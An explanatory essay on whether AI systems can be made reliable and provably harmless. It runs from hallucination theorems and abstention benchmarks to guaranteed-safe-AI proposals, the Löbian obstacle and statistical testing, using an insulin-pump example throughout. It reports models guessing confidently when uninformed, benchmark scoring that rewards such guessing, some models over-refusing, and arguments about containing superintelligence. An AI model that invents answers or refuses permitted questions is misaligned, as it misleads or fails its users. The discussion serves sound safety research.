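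In their main example, Jen needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second. How long should each treatment last if the total time is to be as short as possible? In symbols, the task is to choose durations *x*₁ and *x*₂, neither of them negative, so as to

minimise *x*₁ + *x*₂, subject to *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ = 1.

Jen should have only the faster treatment. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, that means two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, any split will do.

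This is easy when the question states the rates as fractions. But Bastounis and colleagues, following a 1936 definition of Turing's, also allow a question to describe a rate by a program that calculates it to any requested accuracy. Many programs describe the same number, so many sentences describe the same problem. A program that has printed 0.5000 so far may be calculating exactly one half, or a number that differs from it in the billionth decimal place.

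The first part of the paradox is that a machine can get every problem in such a collection right if it only has to accept one sentence for each problem. Only one problem in each collection has more than one right answer, for example the problem in which both rates are exactly 1/2. The machine can store an answer for the single sentence that describes that problem. For any other sentence, it calculates the two rates more and more accurately until one is clearly larger.

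The second part is that a machine that accepts every sentence for the same problems, and always answers, will *hallucinate* (give a plausible but wrong answer) on infinitely many of them. More time or memory does not help. The machine fails on questions built from its own code. In a simplified example, the second rate is 1/2, and the first comes from a program that runs the machine on this very question. Until the machine answers, the program gives the rate as 1/2. If the machine answers after *k* steps, the program shifts the rate by 2^−*k*, in whichever direction makes the treatment favoured by the machine's answer the slower one. The figures the program gave earlier are still accurate enough, but the machine's answer is now wrong. If the machine never answers, the rates are equal, and it has failed to answer a question for which any split would have been right.

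Anyone who has the machine's code can write such questions down. Bastounis and colleagues show that for any number *N* there are *N* failing questions whose length satisfies

length(question) ≤ length(machine) + 3,300 + log *N*,

if the programs are in MATLAB, a language for numerical work. For a trillion questions the last term is 12, so each is at most 3,312 characters longer than the machine's code.

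The third part shows that checking for wrong answers is strictly harder here than solving the problem, whereas Turing's mathematicians can check a proof more easily than they can find one. Even a checker given one right answer cannot always tell whether a different answer is also right. For example, if "use only the first treatment" is right, then "use only the second" is also right if the rates are equal, but wrong if they differ by a trillionth. Adding randomness does not help, because no randomised checker can be right more than half the time on every input. Bastounis and colleagues say this means a human-level machine could not be "almost sure" of its answers. That overstates the result, because a checker could be useless on these inputs and still be right about 99.9% of the questions people ask.

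The fourth part is that a machine may give a correct answer that no machine can justify. For example, the stored answer for equal rates is right, but for some pairs of programs no one can prove it from the usual axioms of mathematics.

The fifth part is more encouraging. For the same collection of problems, a machine can reason consistently and never be wrong if it is allowed to give up. The user sets a number of minutes, and the machine compares the two rates for that long. It then prints either "I know", with an answer and a proof, or "I don't know". With enough time, it will solve every problem that has a single right answer. If the rates are equal, it will print "I don't know" however long it has.

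Bastounis and colleagues describe this behaviour with an "I don't know" function, which is 1 for each question the machine will answer given enough time and 0 for each question on which it will always give up. No program can calculate this function for the machine in the fifth part, because it would have to tell in advance which questions the machine will never answer. A program can only start with 0 for every question and change it to 1 when an answer turns up. The machine therefore has to try each question and give up at some point if it hasn't found an answer.

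These results assume that the machine will read a question of any length. A language model's code includes its parameters, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and no current model accepts a question that long. Bastounis and colleagues reply that a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of an arbitrarily long string of zeros ending in 1, so a machine with human-level intelligence must accept long inputs too. But nobody could work through hundreds of gigabytes of code to decide which of Jen's treatments is faster. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the failing question needs only the code that handles basic arithmetic, typically a tiny part of the program. That may be true of conventional software, but nobody knows how to separate the arithmetic from the rest of a large neural network. They show ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude solving one chemotherapy problem and failing on another,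 but this is ordinary unreliability and doesn't test the theorem.

A wrong answer may also not hurt the patient. In the simplified example above, the machine recommends the slower treatment, but the two rates may differ by only a billionth. Jen would then receive almost exactly the right dose in almost the shortest possible time, and she would not notice the difference. The answer still counts as wrong because its durations are far from the correct ones.

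### Whether language models abstain when they should

Ordinary questions are a more serious problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when her vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which she hasn't mentioned. A reliable system would point this out or ask for the weight.

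Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that a system should not answer definitely, for example because they leave out a necessary fact, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. They counted any response that avoided a definite answer as abstention. The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but hardly ever abstained on MediQ, a medical set. Size made almost no difference among versions of the Llama model with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Training to reason step by step before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two models that were compared with their originals. These models often made up the missing fact, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Instructing models to take more care helped but did not solve the problem. Another language model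 graded the responses and was right in 88% of the cases that people checked, so small differences in these results mean little.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. If so, some of these models have the information they need to abstain.

The wording of a question also affects the answer, which is the everyday form of the inconsistency that Bastounis and colleagues study. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and people that do not exist. Six models wrongly treated them as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they exist, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they mean. Results ranged from 7.3% for one small model to 73.3% for another, and models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

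Users cannot reliably spot a guess by its tone. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that did express doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, against 40.2% for the rest, so expressed doubt is some warning of error, but answers without it are still often wrong. The study also included questions whose subject was unclear. Of 471 attempts to answer them, only 5.7% stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing before answering.

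Models have become better at admitting that they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test of expert knowledge that gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. In an earlier set of 2026 results, the lowest rate was 17% and the best net score was 33 out of 100. In the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the company had removed questions that had become too easy, but removing them lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the higher net score.

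A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give little help, since one that never answered anything would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% and score of 54 imply that it answered roughly 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave no answer or only a partial one to the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a lower net score because it was wrong more often. The test also measures recall of facts, and a model that declines to answer when it can't recall a fact may still answer when the user has left out necessary information, such as the dog's weight.

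Some models abstain too much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half the questions. Some abstention is useful, though, because it can reduce hallucination. In the same test, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each passed the first check of basic knowledge on 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer nearly a third and Gemma hardly any.

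### How scoring rewards guessing

Part of the explanation is how developers test their models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces the errors to two stages of development. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a particular person's birthday can only produce a plausible date. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

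Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, and adds that human raters, whose preferences are used in training, often prefer confident answers. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

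The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to take away *L* points for a wrong answer and to tell the model so in the question. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, and abstaining is worth 0. Guessing therefore pays only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right when the penalty is 3, or more than 90% likely when the penalty is 9.

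Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalties stated, the safeguard improved every model's score. This is good evidence that the usual scoring gives developers a reason to reject such safeguards, but weaker evidence that different scoring would produce reliable models, because the researchers did not retrain any model under the new rules.

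OpenAI, where most of these researchers worked, states in *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This agrees with both theorems, which allow a system to avoid every false statement provided it leaves some questions unanswered.

### When silence leaves someone worse off

A system that never makes a false statement can still harm people, because declining to answer can leave someone worse off than a reasonable guess would have.

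The harm from not answering depends on what the user can do next. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that cannot answer tells the user where to find reliable information. In the dog example, the chatbot only has to ask for the dog's weight, and the owner can weigh the dog and have the right dose a few minutes later. A person who has to act immediately may not have time to do either.

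Kalai and colleagues' rule gives abstention a value of zero, which suits an exam. If silence instead costs the user *S* points, the system should answer when *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) is greater than −*S*, which means when

*p* > (*L* − *S*) / (1 + *L*).

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3 and silence a penalty of 2, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 25%. If silence is as bad as a wrong answer, the system should always give its best guess. An insulin controller is often close to this position, since even doing nothing is a choice of dose.

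Suppose a man with diabetes feels shaky at bedtime, cannot find his meter and asks his companion chatbot whether he should eat something. Its answer is 60% likely to be right. Under the exam rule with a penalty of 3, it should reply "I don't know". That reply would be accurate, but he might go to sleep with dangerously low glucose.

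## Whether harmlessness can be proved in advance

If a manufacturer could prove, before selling a system, that it will never harm its user, nobody would have to weigh wrong answers against silence. Engineers already prove some facts about programs in advance through formal verification, which treats a program as a mathematical object whose behaviour follows from its text. But there are limits to what anyone can prove about programs in general, and some researchers conclude from these limits that nobody can verify harmlessness.

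### Rice's theorem and a program that harms when another halts

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result that no program solves the halting problem. His theorem is about properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs, if any, it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property, for example printing 7 for some input, and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it. The theorem does not cover whether a program has more than a hundred lines, which can be checked by counting them, because a long program and a short one can compute the same thing.

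The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Let *P* be the property, and suppose that a program that loops for ever on every input lacks it. (If it has *P*, the same argument works for "not *P*".) Let *G* be a program that has *P*. For any program *T* and input *I*, we can write a program *M* that first runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result, and then runs *G* on *M*'s own input. If *T* halts on *I*, *M* computes exactly what *G* computes, so it has *P*. If *T* runs for ever, so does *M* on every input, and it lacks *P*. A program that could always decide whether *M* has *P* would therefore solve the halting problem.

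Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make the same move with harm. They assume, generously, that somebody has defined harm exactly. They then imagine a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which always correctly reports whether running program *R* on data *D* will harm people. A second function would use it to block harmful programs and let all others run. To show that Harm cannot exist, they write a program called HaltHarm, which takes *T* and *I* and does two things:

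1. run *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world;
2. run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and then stops.

In an insulin pump, HarmHumans could empty the whole reservoir into the user. HaltHarm's first step hurts nobody, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*. If a program could compute Harm, we could run it on HaltHarm to find out whether *T* halts on *I*, for any *T* and *I*. No program can do that, so no program can compute Harm.

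Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, but they state it as if it covered every property that some programs have and others lack, such as having more than a hundred lines. Their proof doesn't depend on this. However, it assumes there is no time limit, so it doesn't rule out a test for whether a pump's program will empty the reservoir within ten years.

### Why particular programs can still be proved safe

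The theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but a manufacturer needs a proof for only one. Yampolskiy argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people can hope for "safer AI" but never for AI that is 100% safe. Even he accepts that current tools can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. His pessimism is about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

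Undecidability doesn't make any particular program impossible to check. It means, as Alfonseca and colleagues say, that the method of checking has to become more complex without limit as the programs grow. Their example of busy beavers supports this point more than it supports their own case. A busy beaver is a program for a very simple kind of computer that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before halting. No program can recognise all busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the question was open even for programs with five internal states, because about 40 of these seemed to run for ever and nobody could prove it. They reasoned that a superintelligence, which is vastly more complicated, must be harder still to check. But in 2024 a group of volunteers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

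A checker can also block any program it cannot prove harmless within a set time, such as an hour. If its proofs are sound, it never approves a harmful program. It will block some harmless ones, as Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows it must, but a manufacturer can rewrite a blocked program to make it easier to check. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that an arbitrarily small but positive error rate will always remain, which is right only if blocking a harmless program counts as an error.

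General-purpose systems are harder to prove harmless. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a recent restatement of the undecidability argument, claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. This is true of a single fixed program that can run any other program it is given, because deciding whether it will halt on a given input is then the halting problem. A companion chatbot that writes and runs code for its user comes close to being such a program. But its developer doesn't have to predict what all that code will do, because she can stop the code after a minute and prevent it from doing anything except displaying text. Alfonseca and colleagues object that a system restricted enough to verify could not help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. They may be right, but a system with a narrower purpose, such as an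 insulin controller, doesn't need to help with those problems.

### Building from proved parts

Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing what to build. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a finite set of parts that provably have a desired property and a finite set of ways to combine them that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

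Their example is whether a program halts. Each layer of a standard neural network does a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then applies a simple function, so it finishes in a known time, and so does a stack of fifty layers. Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model produces its reply piece by piece until it generates a marker that ends the text, and it might never generate one, so developers set a maximum length. If they put the model inside another loop so that it can act repeatedly as an agent, the system may run forever unless that loop has a limit too.

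If a program always halts and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, someone can in principle test all 2^*L* inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest that around 2^80 cases might be manageable, but an insulin controller exceeds that number once its dose depends on ten glucose readings. For neural networks, they suggest a shortcut of examining the regions of input within which the network behaves linearly.

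The fixed input length is essential. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs some program *T* for *n* steps, and prints "harm" if *T* has halted by then and "fine" otherwise. It always halts, but deciding whether it prints "harm" for some *n* means deciding whether *T* ever halts. The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), therefore overstates the result. Melo and colleagues are more careful in the text of the earlier version, which says that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee alignment.

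Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that uses a judge function to check each output together with the input that led to it. If the judge rejects an output, the filter substitutes a harmless dummy output that the judge accepts. The filtered system therefore satisfies the judge by construction, whatever the original system does, provided that the original system and the judge always halt. Melo and colleagues admit that the difficult part is writing the judge.

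### Whether "does not harm" can be a proved part

Actions that are harmless on their own often don't stay harmless when combined. Halting is different, because two steps that each finish will also finish when one follows the other. Suppose a man's insulin pump has an automatic controller, and he also uses a phone app that calculates doses for meals. Either would give him a safe dose for his lunch if it acted alone, but if both act, he gets twice the insulin he needs. Similarly, an AI companion's suggestion that its user stay in tonight may do him no harm, but three hundred such suggestions in a year may lead him to lose his friends.

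Whether a program's output causes harm depends on who receives it. Ten units of insulin may be right for one person and fatal for another. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to harm, because it covers only properties of what a program computes. For the same reason, nobody can prove harmlessness from the program's text alone.

Engineers deal with the first difficulty by stating the conditions under which each part does no harm, so that proofs about the parts can be combined. For example, the app's dose might be guaranteed not to take glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a common threshold for low blood sugar, if no other device has given insulin in the last four hours. A proof about the whole system then has to show that this condition holds, and it will fail if the pump's controller also doses for lunch. Because the guarantee refers to the user's glucose, the proof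 also needs a mathematical description of his body.

The filter has a problem too, because Melo and colleagues require the judge to accept at least one output for every input, and some inputs have no harmless output. If a user's glucose is 50 and falling, no dose of insulin is harmless, and neither is giving none, because a pump that delivers only insulin cannot raise glucose.

### Guaranteed safe AI

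Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the most ambitious plan for such proofs in a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that safety-critical AI systems should have quantitative guarantees, and that testing alone cannot supply them. Their approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit.

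In their formal version, a policy π chooses the system's actions from its past observations and actions. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification gives each pair of policy and model a score,

ψ(π, *m*), between 0 and 1,

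which could be, for example, the lowest probability the model allows that the user's glucose stays above 70 overnight. The verifier calculates or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the score is in a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. Methods that would cover every possible input if they ran forever rank higher, but such a method alone doesn't show how much is left to check. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier at least gives a formula for how much it hasn't covered. At level 9, it gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct within the model. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

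The history of bridges offers a comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, though even a rate that low does not assure that a bridge will never fail.

### A guarantee for an insulin controller

A much simplified insulin controller shows how the three components work together. Suppose the sensor reads 150 mg/dL and no insulin from earlier doses is still working. The world model contains these assumptions about the next four hours:

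- the true glucose level is within 15 of the reading;
- one unit of insulin lowers it by between 30 and 50;
- everything else, such as food and exercise, changes it by between −20 and +60.

The specification is that glucose must be at least 70 after four hours. For a dose of *u* units, the verifier takes the worst case the model allows:

150 − 15 − 20 − 50*u* ≥ 70, so *u* ≤ 0.9.

For any glucose reading *r*, the verifier limits the dose to (*r* − 105)/50 units, which is 0.9 units at a reading of 150. The controller may propose 1.2 units because it has learnt that one unit usually lowers this user's glucose by only 35, but the verifier still allows no more than 0.9. Nothing the controller learns can change the limit, so the guarantee holds however it adapts. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise place no restriction on how developers produce the system that the verifier checks.

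If the model is wrong, the guarantee fails. After hard exercise, a unit might lower the user's glucose by 60. In the worst case, a "safe" dose of 0.9 units would then take it to 61. The engineers could widen the range to include 60, which reduces the limit to 0.75 units. But wider ranges make the controller less useful. If glucose must also not exceed 180, the worst case for high glucose is 150 + 15 + 60 − 30*u*, which is at most 180 only if *u* is at least 1.5. No dose satisfies both requirements, so the verifier would have to reject every dose, even though most doses near one unit would turn out fine. The engineers would need to relax the upper limit or find a narrower model that is still true. This is less of a problem for a real controller, which measures again every five minutes and can correct a high reading later.

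It is harder to prove that something will never happen than that it won't happen tonight. In this model, glucose can fall by 20 every four hours even without insulin, so a true value of 135 could drop to 55 after sixteen hours, and the pump cannot stop it. A longer proof therefore has to assume that the user eats something when the alarm sounds, but he might sleep through it. Even for the insulin controller, the world model has to predict what a person will do.

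### Putting people in the model

Critics think such models will never be good enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. He also notes that the formal guarantee for the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars covered only the program, not the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that one kind of proposal would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

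*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the approach, accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that says only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right without predicting the temperature. Similarly, the ranges in the insulin example do not predict the user's glucose. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and usually much more. It also needs less data about starting conditions than an exact model. A separate monitor can check for readings outside the model's ranges and switch to a more cautious controller.

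Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat people in the same way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. Instead, the world model would list a set of possible behaviours for each person, without saying how likely they are, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe under all of them. For the insulin user, the set might include eating at once, eating an hour late and sleeping through the alarm, and a proof that covers all three would not require anyone to predict which will happen.

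This works for the insulin user because a person's behaviour affects his glucose in a few ways that doctors can put limits on. It is harder to do for the companion. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Such a model would have to include every way people really react to words, so it would allow for somebody reacting disastrously to almost any reply, even a kind one or silence. The verifier would then reject everything the companion could say. If the modellers leave out the rare reactions, the verifier can approve some replies, but the guarantee will be false for the people who have those reactions.

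Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models more generally. They argue that an AI system that can seriously threaten humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. That may be true for a system that plans to escape human control. But an AI companion can hurt a lonely man without any plan, just by being pleasant to talk to every evening, so the argument gives no reason to think anyone can model him.

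Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer can object that the range of 30 to 50 is too narrow, which is much harder to do with assumptions hidden in training data. An explicit assumption can still be false, and the paper gives a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a controller that sets a dose every five minutes, an ε of one in 100,000 gives a confidence of only about 35% over a year.

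Dickson thinks guarantees would cover short periods at best. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and letting it continue only if it passes verification again. With the same ε, the confidence for a single hour is about 99.99%. But a user lives through all 8,760 hours of the year, so repeating the verification helps only if somebody uses the new readings to correct the model.

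### Writing down what counts as harm

Even with a perfect model of the user, someone would still have to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that this is routine for automatic controllers, where "stay in this region" is often enough. The insulin specification above, for example, is a single inequality. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. Engineers can define what it means for a driverless car not to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly what it means for the car to recognise one correctly.

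The equivalent for the companion would be never to give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues use almost the same example to show how hard specification can be. Whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person and the world, so the definition would need a very detailed world model. They consider requiring instead that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but it is difficult for a verifier to find out what a neural network believes. People also disagree about borderline cases.

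A developer could choose a substitute that is easier to measure, such as how often the user mentions seeing friends. But under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. If the developer trains the companion to increase mentions of friends, it may simply learn to ask about them more often. The verifier could then correctly certify that the companion meets its target, even though the user is only talking about his friends more, not seeing them more.

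Dalrymple and colleagues' appendix offers a general definition of harm close to the one by Beckers and colleagues. Joseph Halpern co-wrote both papers, and both definitions rely on a default level of well-being. Dalrymple and colleagues call theirs a starting point and say that using it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge". The user, his sister and the company would first have to agree on the user's default level of well-being, which a proof can't settle.

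They reply to such objections that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so theirs is not the only one with this difficulty. They also expect AI to help, for example by finding cases in which two proposed specifications conflict. That would help people who are trying to write down what they already agree on, but it would be less useful to the lonely man and his sister, who may understand each other's view perfectly and still disagree.

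### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The main public attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs first.

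ARIA has since cancelled its plan to give £18 million to a team that would develop specialised machine learning for the programme, and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear soon without the team's work.

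Nora Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, gave another reason in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while another team attacks the results. Ammann lists medical-device controllers among the possible later applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

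Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. An earlier American programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The main obstacle has been the amount of work such proofs take, which AI may reduce. But engineers can state many security properties entirely in terms of software, so success there would be little evidence that anyone can model a companion's user.

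Ammann's plan also includes an example specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". To apply it to the insulin pump, someone would first have to decide whether doing nothing means leaving the insulin flowing or stopping it. If doing nothing also means keeping the alarm silent, a controller that never sounds the alarm could meet the specification.

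### Learners that prove their own changes

A proof made before release can cover later learning if it holds for everything the system might learn, as the dose limit does. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more flexible design, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is worthwhile. It starts with a program for acting in the world and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own program and the utility it should maximise. While one part of the machine acts, another searches for proofs. If the search proves that making a particular change now will give more expected utility than continuing to search, the machine makes the change. It can even replace the part that searches for proofs.

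Schmidhuber's condition is about utility, and a change with higher expected utility may still harm someone. A safety version of the condition would require a proof that the changed system still meets its specification. Waiting for such a proof would be safe only if the existing version is safe. The proof would also rely on axioms about the environment, which are a world model with all the problems described above.

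Most of what an adaptive system learns comes without proof. Last night's readings may suggest that a unit of insulin lowers the user's glucose by 45, but they cannot prove it. An insulin controller can only prove something like "any estimate between 30 and 50 leads to an acceptable dose", which lets it change its estimate freely within that range. To use an estimate outside the range, it would need new axioms, and somebody would have to decide whether the evidence justifies them.

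### Löb's theorem and trusting a successor

A stranger difficulty arises if the learner replaces the part that checks proofs. Suppose controller *A* reasons with a system of axioms and rules called *T*, and is evaluating a successor, *B*, that will give any dose it can prove safe in *T*. Although *B* would use the same standard of proof as *A*, *A* can't tell in advance which proofs *B* will find. To approve *B*, *A* must therefore prove in *T*, for every dose, that *if the dose can be proved safe in T, then it is safe*.

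The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why it can't do this. His theorem says that, for any statement φ and any system *T* strong enough for arithmetic,

if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* proves φ.

Suppose a hundred units is an unsafe dose. If *A* could prove that *T* is trustworthy about this dose, then by Löb's theorem *T* would prove that a hundred units are safe. So *T* can give *B* the general approval only if *T* proves dangerous falsehoods. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) informally state the theorem as saying that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness.

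Löb's theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", and let *T*′ be *T* with the added assumption that φ is false. Then *T*′ can prove that *T* does not prove φ. But *T*′ is inconsistent only if *T* proves φ, so *T*′ can in effect prove its own consistency. By Gödel's result, *T*′ must be inconsistent. The assumption that φ is false therefore contradicts *T*, which means that *T* proves φ.

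Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. *A* cannot justify installing *B* using only *T*, even though *B* may be safe and a human engineer who believes that *T* is sound can reasonably install it.

One way round this is to give *A* a stronger system, *T* plus an axiom that *T*'s proofs about doses are correct. *A* can then approve *B*. But *B* has only *T*, so it can approve only a successor with an even weaker system. Engineers could start with ten such axioms stacked, but a controller that replaced its proof system every day would use them up in ten days.

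A controller with a fixed dose limit avoids the problem. *T* can prove by ordinary arithmetic that, if the world model is right, every dose up to (*r* − 105)/50 units keeps glucose at 70 or above for the next four hours. The proof includes no statement about *T*'s own reliability. *A* can therefore approve any successor that provably compares each dose with the limit before giving it, however it learns. But if one unit lowers the user's glucose by 60 on a given night, any of these controllers could give him too much.

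## How much testing would show that harm is rare

A safety proof for an insulin controller is only as reliable as its model of the user, and people test that model by observing what happens. A developer could instead run the system many times and count how often it harms someone. If it harms no one in those runs, the developer still doesn't know how low the true rate of harm is.

### The rule of three

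Suppose each conversation with a companion chatbot has the same probability *p* of harming the user, and no conversation affects any other. The probability that *n* conversations all pass without harm is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so they look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

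(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test finds no harm, 3 divided by the number of conversations is a 95% upper bound on the rate of harm, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 conversations without harm, the bound is 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this length would find no harm less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this companion has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

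To show that a companion harms its user in fewer than one conversation in a million, testers therefore need about three million clean conversations. If one conversation is harmful, they need about 4.7 million in total. The companion also has to be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of exactly one in a million, it would pass only 5% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a rate of about one in 60 million.

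A large company could manage three million conversations but would still learn little about the risk to vulnerable users, whom the same reply is more likely to harm, or to harm more severely, because of age, illness, crisis or dependence. Suppose one user in a thousand is vulnerable and the testers sample at random. Only about 3,000 of the conversations will be with vulnerable users, so the bound for that group is one in a thousand. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million clean conversations with vulnerable users, and so about three billion in all. The testers could recruit vulnerable people instead, but they would have to identify them in advance and expose them to an untested system.

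Even a rate that passes the test can mean a lot of harm. If people have 100 million conversations with the companion each week, a rate of one in a million means about 100 harmful conversations a week.

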